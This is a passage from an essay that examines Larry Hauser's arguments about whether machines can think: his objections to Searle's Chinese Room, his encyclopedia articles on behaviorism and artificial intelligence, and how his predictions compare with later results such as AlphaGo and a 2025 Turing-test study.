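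If the argument is as bad as Hauser thinks, its influence needs explaining. People who disliked the idea of thinking machines had an obvious reason to welcome it. Hauser is more puzzled by its effect on researchers who believed that computers would think one day but didn't yet. He calls them "high church" believers and attributes to them the following argument:

1. Thinking is a kind of computation.
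2. A universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory, can compute anything computable.
3. Digital computers are universal Turing machines, apart from practical limits.
4. So digital computers can think.

Searle attacks the first premise, so these researchers had reason to worry. They also couldn't easily use Hauser's reply to Searle. If thinking depends on how a program runs in real time, a machine might compute the right answers and still be too slow to think. The second premise doesn't rule this out because it doesn't cover speed. Naive AI avoids this problem because it relies on what computers already do.

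Hauser's explanation is a guess about motives, and he offers little evidence of what particular researchers believed. It also doesn't fit everyone sympathetic to computational theories of mind. Dennett, for example, dismissed the argument as "sophistry" in 1980.

### How much attention has the paper had?

Hauser challenged Searle, or anyone else, to state true axioms from which C1 follows. Searle appears not to have published a reply to the 1997 paper. By April 2024, the publisher's page for the paper listed 13 citations and 1,890 accesses, which is low for a debate on which Google Scholar lists thousands of items. The current Stanford entry includes the paper in its bibliography but discusses only Hauser's 2002 chapter, on whether the man might understand without knowing it. The entry also links to Hauser's annotated bibliography of the debate.

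The neglect is probably partly because other philosophers made some of the same points. The Stanford entry credits Dennett, Chalmers, David Cole and Margaret Boden with the observation that a computer running a program is more than syntax. Hauser acknowledged that Carleton, Moor and Rapaport had anticipated parts of his case.

The 2002 collection that contains Hauser's chapter also includes a defense of Searle by Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Noel. They describe robots that match our outward behavior without being conscious. They think that if Searle were equipped with such a robot's whole system, he would clearly only appear to see with understanding. Rapaport answers that the equipment needed to produce that appearance might be all that seeing with understanding requires.

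In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) called a 1993 book by Jack Copeland the only detailed treatment of the argument's logic that he knew of. He didn't cite Hauser, whose paper had appeared in the same journal. Shaffer objects that there could be a world where, by natural law, meaning emerges from sufficiently complex syntax. This may not trouble Searle, because in Hauser's second version of the derivation, A3 requires only that syntax fail to produce meaning in at least one possible world. Syntax could still produce meaning in others, including ours.

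## What do his encyclopedia articles say about machine thinking?

Hauser wrote three articles for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that bear on machine thinking. They cover the Chinese Room argument, behaviorism and artificial intelligence, and each has his name and Alma College at the end. The articles are undated. He probably wrote the first version of the Chinese Room article before his 1997 paper came out, because a copy printed in July 2005, with a 2001 copyright notice, lists that paper as forthcoming. The email link in that copy has the preset subject line "Loved Your Behaviorism Article!", so the behaviorism article was presumably also online by July 2005. The newest works cited in the behaviorism article date from 2001. The AI article is probably the latest, since it mentions the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. An older, unsigned entry on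 AI in the encyclopedia has a 2001 copyright notice.

### Reporting Searle and disagreeing with him

In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the Chinese Room, Hauser mostly reports the debate and is generous to Searle. He goes through the replies to the thought experiment, gives Searle the last word on each, and includes rejoinders that short accounts often omit. For example, Searle objected that if a man together with some bits of paper could understand Chinese, minds would be everywhere, because we can describe even a stomach as processing information.

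In the "combination reply," a computer that simulates a whole brain controls a robot. Searle conceded that anyone who watched such a robot would be unable to resist crediting it with a mind, but he thought they should take this back on learning that a formal program explained its behavior.

In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the man in the room works alone, like a computer's central processor, while a brain has huge numbers of cells working at once. If he did only one cell's share of the work, nobody would expect him to understand the conversation. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a small part of the instructions. He thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the group would understand Chinese.

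Hauser drops the neutral tone in a postscript. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had called Searle's argument a religious diatribe masquerading as science, and Hauser says he is "with the masquerade party". He then offers observations he hopes are "not too tendentious", including that people's intuitions about the thought experiment conflict so badly that they would do better to examine the derivation.

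Hauser also says that Searle's admirers mostly accept his criticism of AI rather than his own theory, biological naturalism, which holds that brain processes cause consciousness and that consciousness is realized in them. Hauser thinks this theory wavers between mind-brain identity theory, the view that thoughts are biological processes in the brain, and dualism, by which he means the view that thought is essentially conscious experience. Searle argued against identity theory elsewhere, and he allowed that Martians with a different biochemistry might think. Hauser therefore reads him as a dualist, despite Searle's frequent denials.

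This matters for the reply that we judge whether other people understand by how they behave, and should judge computers the same way. Searle said this reply misses the point because he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. Hauser answers that whether computers think just is a question about other minds. That's fair, but Searle's experiment is still relevant. If a man could carry out the whole program without understanding anything, good answers would be weaker evidence of understanding in a computer than in another person.

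### What has to happen between stimulus and response?

Hauser's *Behaviorism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers a movement that explained thought in terms of outward behavior and played down inner experience. John B. Watson launched it in psychology in 1913. He took his model from experiments like Ivan Pavlov's, in which dogs learned to salivate at a bell. Hauser writes this as S → R, a stimulus followed by a response. Later behaviorists such as Clark Hull added the organism's internal states, giving S & O → R.

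Hauser then uses the same arrows to compare theories of what thought is. He begins with the original version of Turing's imitation game, in which a man tries to convince a questioner that he is a woman. However well the man plays, he doesn't become female, because in Hauser's view chromosomes settle that. So if a computer passes for a thinker, what else, if anything, would make it one? Each theory puts something different between the stimulus and the response:

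| Theory | What must connect stimulus and response |
|---|---|
| Dualism | The right conscious experiences |
| Identity theory | The right physical processes, specifically in the nervous system |
| Computationalism | The right computations |
| Behaviorism | Whatever works |

The first three theories each propose an essence of thought, but behaviorism does not. Hauser calls behaviorism the null hypothesis, the view to hold if nobody can show that thought needs a particular inner process. This view closely resembles naive AI, which also puts the burden of proof on those who say thought requires more than intelligent behavior.

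Much of the behaviorism article is history, but Hauser takes sides on the standard objections. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but suppress every sign of it on principle. Other philosophers pointed out that wanting to stay dry makes you carry an umbrella only if you also believe it might rain, so we can't define a desire by behavior alone. Hauser accepts that logical behaviorism, the attempt to define each mental state separately in terms of behavior, seems clearly false. But he thinks a behaviorist can agree that we have to define mental states together and still not require any special kind of experience, brain process or computation. He admits that many philosophers find this weaker behaviorism too boring to bother with. Putnam's example doesn't refute Naive AI, because Naive AI treats behavior as evidence of thought, and evidence can mislead.

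Hauser concedes more on consciousness. He calls behaviorists' replies about pain and mental images mostly "halting and evasive", though he thinks computational theories do no better. It seems that two people could process colors in exactly the same way even if red looked to one as green looks to the other. He expects consciousness to remain scientifically intractable, though it seems morally crucial.

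### Thinking at all and thinking like a person

In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on artificial intelligence, Hauser separates the question of whether machines can think at all from whether their intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. He describes intelligence as the capacity to think extensively and well. Roughly, the more kinds of things something can think about, and the more ways it can think about them, the higher its level of intelligence. A machine could therefore think at the level of an insect, if insects think, and still be far less intelligent than a person.

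Hauser's evidence on the first question starts with very simple devices. If you hold dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor, we naturally say that the thermostat takes the room to be colder than it is and turns on the furnace by mistake. He sees no good reason to stop talking this way. For higher abilities, he cites programs such as Logic Theorist, which in the 1950s proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. He also cites MYCIN, a medical program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood almost as well as human experts but could do nothing else. Hauser thought that all high-level machine intelligence of the time was similarly disconnected. He compares it to the isolated talents of savants, which are real even though they come without general ability.

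He uses the same distinction to interpret the Turing test. Passing is supposed to show that a machine has human-level intelligence, but failing doesn't show that it has none. Descartes did treat the inability to converse as evidence against thought, which is one reason he denied that animals think. Hauser points out that even a machine smarter than we are might be bad at imitating us. At the 2000 Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, questioners identified the computer every time, and Hauser still thought the way machines failed showed a lack of "wisdom and wit".

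### Feelings, rules and freedom

Hauser often answers common objections by granting some difference between computers and people but denying that it stops computers from thinking. For example, he answers the objection that computers have no feelings by suggesting that they may be dispassionate thinkers. People have traditionally regarded passion as an enemy of reason, so the critic needs to explain why thought requires it. If general intelligence does need emotions, engineers might be able to build something that plays the same role.

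Critics also say that computers are brittle. A small fault can crash them, and they seem to need a rule for every situation, while human experts respond by intuition. Hauser replies that this shows only that computers don't think the way we do. He adds that machines with many parallel processors tend to fail more gradually, and that programs that modify themselves can learn to do things nobody programmed them to do.

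His answer on free will differs from the one he gave about Cal. People are physical organisms, so if physics determines what computers do, it presumably determines what we do too. If we are free anyway, computers might be as well. Random events among subatomic particles wouldn't give humans a freedom that computers lack, because computers consist of the same particles, and in any case choosing isn't the same as acting at random.

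Hauser then considers a less abstract version of this objection, that machines lack the will to live. He takes it from Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, whose bounty hunter thinks androids give up when things get hard. Hauser notes that the bounty hunter says this only of some androids, and that the ones he hunts are risking their lives to escape servitude. Hauser thinks the motives of real machines are too simple for a word like "gumption" to apply yet.

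In the AI article, Hauser repeats his charge that the Chinese Room experiment presupposes dualism and adds the systems reply, that the man is only part of what would understand. His 1997 objections to the derivation didn't need this reply. He doesn't mention Searle's rejoinder about memorizing the rules, although he describes it in the Chinese Room article, so a reader who knows only the AI article could easily think Searle had no answer.

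The last objection is that there is nothing it is like to be a computer. Hauser imagines an improved version of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, with inorganic copies of the mechanisms behind human emotion. We can conceive of this android feeling nothing, but he thinks it is easier to conceive of it having feelings. He takes this to refute the objection, which he interprets as the claim that a feeling machine is inconceivable. But a critic could reply that machines have no feelings, even though we can conceive of them having some. Hauser himself relies on this distinction between what is conceivable and what is true when he argues against Searle.

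### Would a thinking machine have rights?

Hauser opens the AI article by explaining why it matters morally whether machines can think. Only rational beings are moral agents and can suffer certain wrongs, such as betrayal, and only sentient beings can feel pain. If computers really think, he asks, don't we owe them rights similar to our own?

The answer depends partly on how thinking and feeling are related, which philosophers dispute. People who say that computers can't think because they have no feelings seem to assume that thought requires feeling. Descartes apparently assumed that feeling requires thought, since he denied that animals feel on the grounds that they don't think. Hauser's replies allow for a machine that has beliefs and makes choices without feeling anything. By the standards he sets out, we could betray such a machine if it were rational enough, though we couldn't hurt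 it.

Hauser links moral standing to being rational or sentient, and having one mental ability falls well short of either. He can therefore hold that Cal, a pocket calculator, thinks without giving it rights. If his view did give calculators rights, that would be a good reason to reject it. He never says how rational a machine would have to be to have moral standing. He also asks whether robots with human-level abilities would have human-level rights and obligations, but leaves the question open.

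### How have his predictions held up?

Hauser wrote that computers played Go only fairly well, that full understanding of natural language was "a distant dream", and that no machine had passed the Turing test. He left open whether one ever would. His remark about Go was out of date by 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

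Programs took longer to pass the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was the human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, well above Turing's target of 30 percent.

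That target may be too low, though. In the same study, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people 23 percent of the time. Hauser valued the test because questioners can ask anything to examine a machine's knowledge and reasoning. Five minutes leaves little time for that, and the persona helps with the human style he thought an intelligent machine might lack. The result shows his statement about the test no longer holds, at least for Turing's five-minute version, but it is weaker evidence of human-level intelligence.

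Hauser's main example of the difficulty of language was the word "pen", which means an enclosure in "the child is in the pen" and a writing implement in "the ink is in the pen". He thought a machine would need common sense to tell the two meanings apart. Today's language models, which are neural networks, handle such sentences easily. Hauser had reported a heated dispute over whether neural networks could deal with language at all, and suggested that a hybrid with older symbolic methods might be needed. But he doubted that anyone could give a machine common sense by writing the facts down, and thought it might have to learn from experience. Learning from experience is closer to what happened, since language models learn mainly from enormous amounts of text.

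None of this would have changed Searle's mind, since he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. It also makes little difference to Hauser's claim that machines can think at all, which he based on much simpler machines.

At the end of the AI article, Hauser forecast that if computation produced general human-level intelligence, this would confirm computationalism. If progress toward that goal kept slowing down, it would count against computationalism by suggesting that intelligence needs something more than computation.

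Machines have since become very good at Go and at language, so computation could still achieve much more when Hauser wrote. But his condition for success requires general human-level intelligence, which isn't the same as being good at those two things.

Even complete success in building machines with human-level abilities would support computationalism less directly than Hauser's wording suggests, because by his own account computers could think even if computationalism were false. Such a machine might think by computing while people think in some other way. Success would therefore be better evidence that computers think than that all thinking is computation.

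Failure to achieve general intelligence wouldn't necessarily show that machines can't think. If general intelligence needed some further ingredient, engineers might be able to supply it artificially. Hauser thought there would be reason to doubt that existing devices think only if that ingredient turned out to be essential to thought of any kind.
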